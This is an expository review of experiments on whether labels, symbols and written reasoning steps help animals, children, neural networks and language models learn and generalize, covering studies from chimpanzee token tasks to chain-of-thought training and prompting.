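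A token could help by turning a hard comparison between two relations into an easy one between two objects. A chimpanzee that has learned a token for "same" can replace the two circles with one such token and the two squares with another, then compare the two tokens. But the test used only pairs of objects, so any such replacement would have happened in the animals' heads, where nobody observed it.

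Christie and Gentner (2014) note that chimpanzees have passed relational matching in as few as 32 trials, but only after training with symbols, and that rhesus macaques fail it even after practice at telling same from different. Christie and Gentner found that three-year-olds, who normally fail the test, also passed it after experience with words for the relation.

Baboons can learn the task without tokens. The Association for Psychological Science's *Monkeys Might Be More Logical Than We Think* reports that Joël Fagot and Roger Thompson, who had also led the chimpanzee study, gave it to 29 baboons with no language training. Six learned it after many thousands of trials. In 2015 Anna Smirnova and colleagues found that two hooded crows passed without training on relations. The crows had learned only to match single items by color, shape or number.

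So an animal can match relations without having a label for them. The tokens may still have made the task much easier, since the chimpanzees' 32 trials are very few compared with the baboons' thousands. But this comparison is weak evidence because it is between different species, includes only a handful of animals, and leaves out the chimpanzees' earlier training. The animals also weren't randomly assigned to learn tokens or not.

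### Numerals in place of candy

The tokens may have changed what the chimpanzees could learn. In another experiment, labels changed how a chimpanzee used a rule she had apparently already learned.

*Counting in Chimpanzees* (Boysen, 1993) describes a task with two dishes of candy and two chimpanzees, Sheba and Sarah. Sheba pointed to a dish, Sarah received the candies in it, and Sheba got those in the other dish. To get more, Sheba had to point to the dish with fewer candies. She had eight sessions with each pairing (one candy against two, four or six) and never did better than chance. Sarah did no better when the two swapped places.

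Boysen then replaced the candies with cards showing numerals. Sheba had learned the numerals from 0 to 8 over several years and could use them to represent amounts. In an earlier experiment she had walked around the laboratory, found a card with a 3 in one place and a card with a 1 in another, and picked out the 4. She got such sums right more often than chance from the first session, although nobody had trained her to add.

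Sheba chose correctly from the first trial when the dishes held numerals. She was right 53 times out of 72 over six sessions with numerals, but only 6 times out of 36 in three sessions with candy, held on days in between. The candy score is well below chance, so she was reaching for the larger amount rather than guessing. The smaller numeral was always 1 in the numeral sessions, so Sheba might have just learned to pick 1. Boysen then tested her with new pairs drawn from all the numerals she knew, and she still chose the smaller one.

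Sarah Boysen and Gary Berntson published the experiment in full in 1995. *Quantity-based interference and symbolic representations in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* (Boysen, Berntson and colleagues, 1996) reported the same immediate switch in five chimpanzees with number training.

Boysen thinks Sheba knew the rule but could not act on it with food in front of her, and that the numeral showed her the amount without the temptation. If so, hiding the food should help even without a symbol. Vlamings (2006), in *How the great apes*, tested four species of great ape on the same kind of task with food instead of numerals. Some individuals of every species solved it, and the apes did better when covers hid the food.

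However, hiding the food can't be the whole explanation. In *Overcoming response bias using symbolic representations of number by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, Boysen, Mukobi and Berntson (1999) offered chimpanzees a numeral on one side and real candy on the other. The chimpanzees chose about as well as they did between two numerals. If the sight of candy had determined their choices, they would have taken it every time and been right only when it was the smaller amount. Interpreting one numeral seems to have been enough to change how they judged the candy as well.

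The same chimpanzees also showed that an animal may learn labels for amounts without learning their order. Boysen taught three of them to pick the larger numeral from the pairs 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 5. She then showed them 2 and 4 together for the first time. Sheba picked the 4. Darrell and Kermit, who had mastered all four training pairs, were as likely to pick the 2. Darrell could reliably name amounts up to four, but he did not treat the labels as a series. Both males passed about a year later, after more training. Boysen also mentions earlier work in which chimpanzees that could produce the right symbol for an object had to learn separately to find the object when someone else used the symbol.

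### Words that add no information

Words can help children even when they describe something in plain view. In 2005 Jeffrey Loewenstein and Dedre Gentner published experiments in which preschoolers watched an experimenter put a card on, in or under a box, and then looked for another card in the same place at a second box. For some children the experimenter named the place ("I'm putting this on the box"). The others heard only "I'm putting this here". Children of about three and a half did better when they heard the spatial word. Four-year-olds did not need the word for this version, but it helped them when the experimenters made the task harder by putting similar-looking objects in different places at the two boxes. The children who had heard the words still did better when they came back a few days later and heard none.

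In a 2007 study of adults, Gary Lupyan, David Rakison and James McClelland tested a version of the objection that words help only by drawing attention to the right thing, as pointing would. Participants learned from drawings of invented aliens which kind to approach and which to avoid. After each choice, everyone found out whether it was right. Some participants then also saw or heard a made-up name for that kind of alien, "leebish" or "grecious". The name added no information, because the feedback had already revealed the category, yet these participants learned faster and still did better after the names stopped. In a second experiment, some participants learned where each kind of alien lived instead of what it was called. The location was as reliable a clue to the category as the name, and they learned it easily, but it didn't help them learn the categories faster.

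This is the best evidence from people that a label does more than supply extra information. Comparing names with locations holds the amount of information constant, which was not possible in the chimpanzee studies. However, the made-up names may have helped because adults have already learned, over their lives, that things with the same name usually belong together. A learner without that experience might gain nothing from the names.

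Other evidence suggests that people can reason without words once they have learned how. Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argued in 2024 that language is mainly a tool for communication rather than thought. They cited people with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their ability to produce and understand language because of brain damage. Some of these people can still do arithmetic, solve logic problems, and reason about causes and other people's beliefs. In healthy people, brain imaging shows little activity in the language areas during many such tasks.

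This is strong evidence against the idea that adults need words for each act of reasoning. It is weaker evidence about learning, because people with aphasia usually acquired their concepts when their language was intact. They also still used some symbols. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues studied three men with severe aphasia who could not use word order to work out who did what to whom in a sentence. The men could still tell apart subtraction problems that differed only in the order of the numbers, and could handle brackets, but they were working with written digits and signs, which are labels too.

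### A network that names the digits it adds

An experimenter can't remove what people and animals have already learned, but can train two copies of a neural network from scratch that differ only in whether they learn a label. In support of their hypothesis, Silver and Mitchell cite a 2021 paper, *Learning Arithmetic from Handwritten Images with the Aid of Symbols*, in which Silver and Galila trained recurrent networks to calculate with pictures of handwritten digits.

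The network takes in four images, one after the other. For 2 × 3, they are a handwritten 2, a handwritten 3, the multiplication sign and the equals sign. The network gives its answer in the last two steps, one digit in each. Silver and Galila used the first two steps, before any answer is due, to make it name the digit it had just seen. They trained five versions, with names for none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the training examples. In the test, all versions received only the images.

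There are 100 possible pairs of digits. For each operation, the networks trained on about 80 percent of the usable pairs, with only four handwritten examples of each pair, and never saw the rest. On familiar pairs in new handwriting, accuracy rose steadily with the share of examples that came with names. On unfamiliar pairs, it stayed below 5 percent however many names the networks had learned. The names apparently helped the networks read the digits but not calculate with them. The networks seem to have looked up answers they had memorized.

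The form of the names mattered a great deal. In the first experiment, the network had to output them in one-hot code, a row of zeros with a single 1 whose position identifies the digit, so 5 is 000001000. The alternative is thermometer code, in which the number of ones equals the digit, so 5 is 000011111. Any two one-hot codes differ in two places, so 5 is as far from 6 as it is from 9. In thermometer code, 5 differs from 6 in one place and from 9 in four. Thermometer code therefore represents how large each digit is and which digits are neighbors.

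Silver and Galila compared the codes on addition alone, using clean digits instead of handwriting. Every network got all the familiar pairs right. On the unfamiliar ones, networks with one-hot outputs were right 5 percent of the time and those with thermometer outputs 90 percent. A network that was not trained on 7 + 3 can use 6 + 3 and 8 + 3 if it has learned that 7 lies between 6 and 8, but a one-hot code contains no information about that order.

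The experiment doesn't establish that better labels caused the jump from 5 to 90 percent, because the code changed for the answers as well as for the names of the digits. A graded answer may by itself make addition easier to learn. This comparison also had no version without names. A third experiment went back to handwriting, used thermometer code throughout and again varied the share of examples with names. Accuracy on familiar pairs again rose with the share of named examples.

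A thermometer code may not be a label. Silver and Galila call both codes symbols, but two years later Silver and Mitchell described the thermometer code as a representation of the concept and wrote that training on it teaches the network a particular internal representation. The later description seems better, because a thermometer code shows the amount it stands for, as a tally does, while a one-hot code is arbitrary, like the numeral 5. On that reading, the arbitrary labels helped the network add pairs it had practiced, but it needed a lesson about quantity and order to add new pairs. Darrell and Kermit could also name amounts correctly before they could put the names in order.

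### Networks that have to say why

Naming a digit tells a network what it is looking at. Other experimenters have made networks state the relation that a task depends on.

In 2022 Andrew Lampinen and colleagues trained agents by reinforcement learning to find the odd one out among several objects in a small simulated room. The odd object might be the only striped one. Agents that learned from rewards alone did poorly. Others also had to predict a sentence explaining why their choice was right or wrong, and these agents learned the task. They never received the explanations as input and did not need them in the test.

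A further experiment showed that the explanations could determine which rule an agent learned. During training, the odd object differed from the rest in color, shape and texture, so the rewards were the same whichever feature an agent used. The explanations mentioned only one of the three. In the test, one object was odd in color, another in shape and a third in texture, and the agents mostly chose the one that was odd in the feature the explanations had mentioned. The explanations gave the agents information that the rewards did not, much as written steps do in the rare-error example of Altabaa and colleagues. Any other signal with the same information might have had the same effect.

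Vankov and Bowers (2019), in *Training Neural Networks to Encode Symbols Enables Combinatorial Generalization*, come closer to separating the symbols from the information. They wanted networks to handle new combinations of familiar things, such as "Mary loves John" after training on "John loves Mary". In addition to the usual answer, they gave ordinary networks a second output, which has several slots for symbols and a grid that records which symbol fills which role, for instance that John does the loving. They randomly changed which slot each symbol had to go into, so that a network could not tie a symbol to one position.

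In their first task, a network received three words with their roles, such as "dog" as subject, "eat" as verb and "steak" as object, and then had to recall the word for one of the roles. Certain combinations, such as "dog" as subject, never appeared in training. An ordinary network was right on 30 percent of these, and a network also trained to produce the symbolic output was right on 74 percent. But the symbolic output included all three pairings on every trial, while the ordinary answer covered only one. The second network therefore received more correction during training, which alone might explain its advantage.

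The second task is more informative. The network saw three colored shapes, one above the other, two of which shared a color or a shape, and had to give the position of the third. In training the odd object was never green. In the test it always was. The results were as follows, where guessing would give 33 percent:

| Training | Correct position of the odd object |
|---|---|
| answer only | 29% |
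| answer only, with a larger network already trained on photographs | 24% |
| answer and a list of the positions, without the relation | 34% |
| answer and the full symbolic output | 99% |

The full output amounts to a statement such as "the middle object is different from the top and bottom ones", which restates the correct answer and adds no fact about the picture. Like the made-up names for the aliens, this extra signal was redundant but still helped. The third row shows that producing symbols was not enough. That network listed "top", "middle" and "bottom" without error, but only the order of the list varied between pictures, and the experimenters dictated the order, so the network could produce the list without using any information about the objects.

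It is less clear why restating the answer as a relation should help with green objects. Vankov and Bowers suggest that it changed the network's internal representations, but their only evidence is the network's accuracy. They also describe two earlier projects on visual puzzles that limit what one can expect from labels. In 2018, David Barrett and colleagues trained networks to output the reason for each answer. This improved the networks' results, but they still did very badly on the hardest new combinations. In 2019, Felix Hill and colleagues improved generalization without labelling the relations. They built training examples whose incorrect options a network could rule out only by considering the relation.

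Later work has strengthened the case that other kinds of training can also teach a network to combine words systematically. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni found that recurrent networks could not carry out a command like "run left" if they had learned "run" and "left" only in other combinations. Five years later they trained a standard transformer on a long series of small invented languages, each with its own words and rules. The transformer then combined new words about as systematically as people did, without any extra symbolic output.

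### Equality without built-in symbols

An older dispute concerned whether neural networks need symbols at all. Gary Marcus and colleagues argued in 1999 that a broad class of neural networks could not learn what "same" means in general without built-in operations on symbols. Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020) revisited the question in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, with the strict rule that no test object could appear anywhere in the training data.

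Under this rule, success depended on how the network received the objects. The network failed with one-hot inputs, as Marcus had predicted. Each object has its own input unit, and the unit for a new object stayed at zero throughout training, so training never adjusted the connections leading from it. Networks succeeded when each object was represented by a list of random numbers, or by a list that had acquired some structure in an earlier task. Every object then uses all the input units, and what the network learns about comparing two lists carries over to lists it has never seen.

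In the hardest task, the network had to judge whether two pairs showed the same relation, the same problem the chimpanzees and baboons faced. A network trained only on single pairs solved it with no further training. Because it compares two things at a time, it has to compare the items within each pair first and then compare the two results.

These results contradict the claim that networks need built-in symbolic operations. They are weaker evidence that labels make no difference, because the network was trained to label each individual pair "same" or "different". The three chimpanzees had similar training, since they learned tokens for the two relations before they had to compare pairs. Geiger and colleagues suggest that earlier training on a simpler task might also explain how some animals solve hard relational problems.

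In another of their experiments, the training data contained examples of sameness but no labels for it. They trained a recurrent network only on sequences in which the first item returned after a different one, as in A B A. The training included no counterexamples and never required the network to classify two items as the same or different. Given a new first item, the network continued with some other item and then repeated the first.

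Geiger and colleagues also argue that solving a sameness task doesn't prove that the solver has a symbol for "same". Newborn babies are sensitive to repetition, and bees can learn to match by sameness in a few trials. If success proved that the solver had a symbol, bees would have one too, and the theory could no longer explain why preschoolers and most monkeys find some versions of the task so hard.

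### Better answers and explicit steps

Labels and symbolic outputs helped some learners handle new cases, though neither was always necessary. They helped most when they identified a relation that the ordinary feedback left vague, or described it in a more useful form. The arbitrary names for digits did not have this effect.

Better generalization does not show that the learner's inference became explicit. In the network experiments, the label is a second output alongside the answer. Unlike a written token in a language model, it is not fed back into the network. Silver and Galila say that their network does not use the digit symbols explicitly to do the arithmetic. In Vankov and Bowers's networks, the answer and the symbolic statement come from the same internal layers, and neither depends on the other. The network can produce a correct statement, such as "the middle object is different",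 without using it to find the answer, so deleting the symbolic output after training would not change any answers.

Learning to produce labels might still have given the network an internal step that corresponds to them, but accuracy alone can't show whether it did. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) explain what it would take to show that a network carries out a particular step. Their example is again the comparison of two pairs. In a simple circuit for this task, one gate computes whether the first two inputs are equal, a second does the same for the other two, and a third computes whether the outputs of the first two gates match.

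They also describe a small neural network that does the same job. Two of its units compute x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ and replace any negative result with zero, so both are zero exactly when the first two inputs are equal. To test whether these units act as the first gate, an experimenter runs the network on two equal pairs, for which it outputs a match, and then overwrites the two units with the values they have when the first pair is unequal. If the units act as the first gate, the network should now output that the pairs do not match, as the circuit does when someone flips its first gate. The network carries out the circuit's computation if its output agrees with the circuit's under all such changes.

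Silver and Galila found a candidate for this kind of test in the network with thermometer outputs. A few of its units changed sharply when the plus sign arrived after 7 and 3, and they interpret this change as the signal to carry a one. They saw no such change in the one-hot network, which got the sum wrong. To check their interpretation, they could have copied the activity of those units into a run on 7 + 2 and looked at whether the tens digit of the answer changed from 0 to 1. If it did, those units would hold an intermediate result that the network uses, and that result would be the carry. The inference would still be implicit, because the network never writes the carry down.

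## Experiments that train networks on written steps

Written steps are fed back into the network as input, unlike the labels in the network experiments, so they can be part of the inference as well as the training. To find out what the steps contribute, experimenters train copies of the same network on the same problems with steps, without steps, or with steps that contain a chosen kind of error.

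### Long addition on a scratchpad

In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) took language models already trained on web text and trained them further on particular tasks (fine-tuning). For 29 + 57, the model had to write out the method children learn at school: 9 + 7 gives 6 and carries 1, then 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, so the answer is 86. The researchers trained other copies on the problems and answers alone.

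The training problems used numbers of up to eight digits. Above a certain size, models with a scratchpad learned to add such numbers, but models without one failed even at one billion weights, the largest size tested. On numbers of nine and ten digits, models without a scratchpad failed completely, while those with one did better the larger they were. Addition fits into a single pass, so the difficulty lay in learning, as with parity, and not in circuit depth.

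The scratchpad models also received more correct answers in training, one for every column. To test whether that alone explained the gain, Nye and colleagues trained scratchpad models further to give the sum directly. These models did no better than models that had never used a scratchpad. This is fair evidence that the extra answers don't fully explain the gain, although the second round of training may have erased some of what the models learned in the first.

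Steps can be harder to learn than answers. In another task, a model with 137 billion weights had to predict the output of short Python programs, either directly or by first writing down the value of every variable after each line. After training on 374 problems, it solved 10 percent of the test problems when it answered directly and only 5 percent when it wrote the steps. With about 17,000 more programs in the training set, the direct score fell to 5 percent and the score with steps rose to 17 percent. Adding two more large collections of code raised the score with steps to 27 percent.

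Accuracy still falls on problems longer than those in training. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer from scratch on artificial school word problems that take up to 15 operations, each with a correct written solution. It solved 99 percent of new problems with 15 operations, 83 percent of those with 20 and 58 percent of those with 23.

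### Combining facts from separate examples

A network that has learned that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964 should be able to say when Barack's wife was born. In *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested this in an artificial world with 2,000 entities and 200 relations. They trained an eight-layer transformer on all the single facts, and on two-part questions that used only 95 percent of those facts. One copy learned to answer the two-part questions directly, while another had to write the linking entity (Michelle, in the example above) before the answer.

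Both copies eventually answered new questions about the 95 percent. The copy with steps needed about 4,000 updates, whereas the answer-only copy had to keep training long after it had fitted its training set. The answer-only copy never succeeded on questions about the other 5 percent, even after millions of updates. Training with steps brings accuracy on these questions close to 100 percent, according to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026).

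A network trained only on answers can fit its training set by memorizing the answer to each two-part question, without identifying the linking entity, such as Michelle. With enough further training, it does learn to identify that entity. Yao and colleagues translated the activations at each layer into the words they most strongly predicted, and swapped in activations from other runs to see which ones affected the output. In the network trained only on answers, the linking entity appeared at layer 5, and higher layers retrieved the second fact.

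This two-stage method still fails for the remaining 5 percent. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, attribute the failure to the position in which facts appear during training. The upper layers learn to look up a fact only if it has been the second half of a two-part question. The network can recall the other facts when a question starts with them, but by the time it has found Michelle, the computation has passed the layers that can do this. If the network writes "Michelle", the name enters at the bottom layer again, and the network only has to recall a single fact that it already knows.

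In the network trained on steps, the linking entity appeared at layer 3 for familiar facts and at layer 5 for the others. Yao and colleagues suggest that finding it earlier leaves more layers for the second half of the question. This explanation seems unnecessary, because the next forward pass has all eight layers anyway. Yao and colleagues also found that two layers were enough for a network that writes the linking entity. In a further test, they passed the input through a step-trained network's layers twice, with a placeholder in place of the entity's name, and the network still predicted the right answer. The second pass through the same layers apparently helped more than the written name did.

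A network can learn to combine all the facts without writing steps. Venuto and Venuto used a smaller world of 200 entities and showed an ordinary answer-only transformer each single fact a second time, with a placeholder that moved the fact's relation to the position of the second relation in a two-part question. The transformer then handled every combination. It failed if only the held-out facts had the padding, or if the training set contained no two-part questions. So the failure without steps came from the training data rather than a limit of the design, though this fix requires knowing which position to fill.

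*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) reports that networks trained on written steps handled some kinds of held-out material in some training runs but not in others, and never handled held-out first entities.

Yao and colleagues also put errors into the training steps. The network's performance hardly fell when the linking entity was right and fewer than a fifth of the final answers were wrong. Errors in both the linking entity and the answer did far more damage, even at rates of only 5 and 10 percent, so the content of the steps matters a good deal in this task.

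### Steps from the wrong problem

An experiment with mazes gave a very different result. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with about 380 million weights to find a path through a grid of 30 by 30 cells. The written steps, which they call a trace, came from A\*, a standard search method. A\* keeps a list of cells it could visit next and always explores the one with the lowest sum of distance from the start and estimated distance to the goal. The trace has an entry for each time A\* adds a cell to the list or finishes with one, so a program can check every entry.

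They then shuffled the traces among the training problems. Each maze kept its correct path but came with the search through some other maze. The networks trained on 500,000 mazes of one type, and the test covered five types. The figures are percentages of mazes solved:

| Training mazes | Steps in training | Uniform mazes | Short dead ends | Long corridors | Caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
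| uniform | none | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| uniform | correct | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| uniform | swapped | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| random walls | correct | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| random walls | swapped | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

Networks trained on swapped traces did about as well on the familiar uniform mazes as networks trained on correct ones, and often did better on unfamiliar types. The networks trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace. Valmeekam and colleagues found the same pattern for random walls when they repeated the training from different initial weights.

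A swapped trace contains no information about the maze the network has to solve, but it gives the network many extra forward passes. It also teaches some general patterns, since even a search through the wrong maze moves between neighboring cells. The comparison includes no filler tokens of the same length, so it can't separate these two effects. Correct traces may also be harder for the network to write. About 36 percent of the traces from the network trained on correct searches of uniform mazes contained a malformed entry, against 10 percent for its counterpart trained on swapped traces. This difference could explain part of the advantage of swapped traces.

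When a smaller training set mixed correct and swapped traces, accuracy first fell as the share of swapped traces rose, then recovered. With all the traces swapped, it matched or exceeded the result for correct traces. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that steps need to be consistent but don't have to be correct. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths didn't fix the invalid traces either. In the network trained on correct searches among random walls, accuracy on that type of maze rose from 56 to 89 percent, while the share of solved mazes with a valid trace fell from 81 to 43 percent.

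The result doesn't hold for longer arithmetic problems. Puduppully and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the maze study, trained a network on word problems paired with the solutions to other problems. The network still solved nearly all problems with up to four operations, but only 30 percent of those with 11 and 20 percent of those with 15. On problems longer than those in its training set, it scored 16 to 20 percent, while always answering 0 would have scored about 15 percent.

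One difference is that the answer to a maze is a long list of positions or moves, and the network can use each one it has written to find the next. The answer to a word problem is a single number, so without useful steps the network has to do all the computation before writing it. This can't be the whole explanation, because networks trained only on paths wrote the same kind of answer as the other maze networks and solved 10 percent of the uniform mazes. But the arithmetic results fit the proofs, in that irrelevant steps do no harm when the problem is short enough to solve without written steps.

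Puduppully and colleagues also scrambled tokens in the correct solutions. At a rate of 10 percent, accuracy was as good as with clean solutions, even on the longest problems, although none of the network's own solutions passed the check. The failed checks are only weak evidence that the solutions were meaningless, because one garbled sentence is enough to fail and most of the intermediate results were still there. At 30 percent, accuracy on problems with 15 operations dropped from 99 to 75 percent. The network trained on correct solutions also wrote invalid ones. On the hardest problems, 32 percent of its right answers came with an invalid solution, and more than half of these solutions had correct arithmetic but used the wrong quantities.

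### Models pretrained on human text

Experiments on small networks trained on artificial tasks may reveal little about language models. A language model has already learned from billions of sentences in which "so" introduces a consequence and "340" means 340, while nothing in the training of a network that has seen only mazes would lead it to use steps as a person would.

Valmeekam and colleagues ran one test that bears on this reply. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, on 50,000 uniform mazes, with the search written out in English sentences. They describe the results as largely consistent with those from the small networks. The figures look different to an outsider. On uniform mazes, all three versions solved 98 percent or more. On mazes with long corridors, correct steps led to 99 percent, answers alone to 78 and swapped steps to 77. In caves, answers alone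 did best with 62 percent, ahead of correct steps with 53 and swapped steps with 38. Swapped steps gave this model practically no advantage over having no steps, whereas in the small networks they had raised accuracy on uniform mazes from 10 percent to 83. (The model may have trained on mazes before, which would explain why it needed so little help.)

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, tested whether models can learn from written solutions that contain mistakes. They had one model write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems, which produced 22,222 solutions with a correct final answer and 25,778 with a wrong one. They then fine-tuned several pretrained models on either the correct or the wrong solutions. The models trained only on wrong solutions reached 97.7 percent of the accuracy of those trained on correct ones. They also improved on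 the problems whose wrong solutions they had trained on. On these problems, one model with four billion weights went from 13 to 35 percent accuracy, and the same model trained on correct solutions reached 36 percent.

Yu and colleagues conclude that the models learned a way of working, such as breaking a problem into parts and keeping a long derivation going, more than they learned facts. This is a weaker claim than the one about mazes. A solution with an arithmetic slip still addresses the right problem, and most of its sentences may be true. The study shows that a wrong final answer does little harm, but it does not show what irrelevant reasoning would have done.

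Correct solutions can also be poor training material. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), models learned less from correct solutions when the model that wrote them had been given the answer. Such solutions tend to state the answer near the start and then justify it, and a filter that keeps only correct solutions doesn't remove them. So for a pretrained model, it seems to matter whether the text works toward an answer. That is part of the text's meaning, even if some lines are wrong.

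### A vocabulary with no prior meaning

Even if steps need to carry information, they may not need to be in words. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) had pretrained models reason in invented tokens, a method they call Abstract Chain-of-Thought. They added 64 tokens to the vocabulary, with names such as A, F and BB. Each starts as a random vector with no meaning. The model can write a sequence of up to 128 of these tokens before it responds.

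A warm-up trains the model to use the invented tokens. Each training example consists of a question, a worked solution in English, a string of invented tokens and the answer. The invented tokens can attend to the English solution, but Ramji and colleagues block the answer from doing so, so information from the solution can reach the answer only through the activations at the invented tokens. The strings are random in the first round, and the model chooses the tokens in later rounds. Each round ends with a phase without the English solution, in which the model writes invented tokens from the question alone and trains on them together with the right answer.

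After three rounds comes reinforcement learning. The model writes several strings and responses for each question, another language model grades the responses, and training makes the better ones more likely, along with the strings that led to them. The results for Qwen3-8B, with its built-in reasoning mode switched off, include these:

| Training | MATH-500 accuracy (%) | Tokens | HotpotQA score | Tokens |
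|---|---|---|---|---|
| no further training | 82.4 | 1,205 | 51.1 | 527 |
| identical pause tokens | 78.6 | 142 | 49.0 | 173 |
| answers only | 85.8 | 394 | 51.3 | 331 |
| English steps and reinforcement learning | 92.6 | 1,671 | 58.1 | 735 |
| invented tokens, reinforcement learning only | 82.0 | 118 | 49.0 | 149 |
| invented tokens, warm-up only | 88.0 | 173 | 53.7 | 174 |
| invented tokens, warm-up and reinforcement learning | 90.8 | 144 | 58.8 | 171 |

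On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the invented tokens came within two points of English with 11.6 times fewer tokens. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, they did slightly better than English with 4.3 times fewer. The token counts include the response.

The saving in tokens shrinks on harder mathematics. On the 2025 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, the model scored 24.4 percent with invented tokens and 25.6 percent with English. It used 3,438 tokens in the first case and 9,343 in the second. At most 128 of the 3,438 can be invented tokens, and the rest are ordinary text in the response, so the model may still have done much of its reasoning in words.

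The invented tokens seem to do more than give the model extra computation. Pause tokens, a kind of filler token, gave it a similar number of extra passes but made it perform worse than before. This comparison is a little unfair, because earlier work had found that pause tokens help only if a model is pretrained with them. The order of the invented tokens also matters. When Ramji and colleagues shuffled them before the model responded, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 90.6 to 82.8 percent. Shuffling the English steps lowered accuracy by 11 points. Reinforcement learning on the model's answers might account for some of the final gain, because the experiment did not include a model trained that way without reasoning tokens.

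The model's answer depends on strings such as C AE F A, from which a reader can learn nothing about the problem. These steps meet two of the three conditions for explicit inference, since they are written and used, but they have no ordinary meaning. However, the model learned to use them from English solutions, and reinforcement learning without the warm-up achieved nothing.

### Computation, supervision or meaning

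An experimenter can isolate the effect of supervision by having every copy of a model write the same kind of steps and varying only the help it gets in training. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) does this with a 16-step variant of parity. At each step the model writes a bit of its own choice and then the parity of everything so far. A model that guesses gets the whole chain right once in 65,536 attempts, so it almost never receives a reward in reinforcement learning. The 1,024 worked examples are also too few for the model to learn the task by imitation.

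One method shows the model most of a correct solution and rewards it for finishing the rest. When only the last step is missing, half of all guesses succeed. Once the model does well on an example, it is shown less of that solution, until it writes the whole chain alone. A model with one billion weights learned the task this way in fewer than 700 updates, while imitation followed by ordinary reinforcement learning taught it only the format. The steps had the same form and meaning in both cases. The method did not help models that had already been through instruction training or had already seen most of the problem types.

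None of these experiments varied computation, supervision and meaning separately in one pretrained model. Sorted by what they credit, the results look like this:

| Source of the gain | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| more computation | swapped traces in mazes (Valmeekam and colleagues) | pause tokens lower accuracy (Ramji and colleagues); swapped solutions fail on long arithmetic (Puduppully and colleagues) |
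| more supervision | partly revealed solutions make a parity task learnable (Amani and colleagues) | scratchpad training does not improve direct addition (Nye and colleagues) |
| what the steps say | wrong linking entities do harm (Yao and colleagues); correct steps help Qwen3-8B in long corridors (Valmeekam and colleagues) | swapped traces work in small maze networks (Valmeekam and colleagues); invented tokens nearly match English (Ramji and colleagues) |

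## Comparisons of the same model with and without written reasoning

Experimenters can also keep a trained model fixed and vary only whether it writes steps before answering, which rules out extra supervision as the cause of any gain.

### The first prompting studies

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put eight example questions with answers before each test question, either with or without a few sentences of reasoning in each example. On GSM8K, a set of multi-step school word problems, adding the reasoning raised the accuracy of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, from 18 to 57 percent, and that of OpenAI's GPT-3 from 16 to 47 percent.

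Most models with fewer than ten billion weights did worse with a chain of thought. The small models wrote fluent steps that made no sense. With a chain of thought, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 34 to 92 percent on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, but fell from 91 to 89 percent on problems with a single operation.

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) gave the model no worked examples and began its reply with "Let's think step by step". A second prompt then asked for the final answer. GPT-3's accuracy rose from 18 to 79 percent on MultiArith and from 10 to 41 percent on GSM8K. It rose little or not at all on easier arithmetic, and fell from 69 to 65 percent on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life.

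Some gains in these comparisons come from the format of the answer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, GPT-3 scored 13 percent without written steps and 55 percent with them. Guessing would score far higher than 13 percent, so the model was probably answering in a form that the scoring didn't recognize. When Kojima and colleagues changed the wording of the request for a final answer, GPT-3 scored 54 percent without steps and 52 percent with them.

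### Equations, dots and late reasoning

Wei and colleagues tried three other prompts to find out what the chain of thought contributes. The table gives the percent accuracy of LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion weights. MAWPS is a collection of mostly easier word problems. In the letters task, the model joins the last letters of the words in a name, so "Lady Gaga" gives "ya". In the coin task, it reads who flips a coin and who doesn't, then determines whether the coin is still heads up.

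| What the model writes | GSM8K | MAWPS | Letters | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| answer only | 6.5 | 43.2 | 5.8 | 49.0 |
| reasoning, then answer | 14.3 | 57.9 | 77.5 | 99.6 |
| equation, then answer | 5.4 | 50.1 | not tested | not tested |
| dots, then answer | 6.4 | 41.3 | 7.2 | 50.7 |
| answer, then reasoning | 6.1 | 43.6 | 0.0 | 50.2 |

Writing only an equation helped with the easier problems but not with GSM8K. Wei and colleagues think the model could not turn a complicated story into a formula in one step. In one of their examples, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a table tennis session and 25 percent more in the next 20. LaMDA wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 and answered 6. The equation takes a quarter of the minutes instead of the points. It happens to equal 9, the correct total, so LaMDA also made an arithmetic error. When it wrote sentences, it worked out 5 points for the second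 period and then 9 in all.

One test had the model write dots instead of reasoning steps, to check whether extra forward passes alone improve its answers. The model wrote as many dots as the equation had characters, and did about as well as with no steps. This is evidence that extra computation alone doesn't help, but only for a fairly short row of dots and a model that had never learned to use them. Some later models do gain from filler tokens like these.

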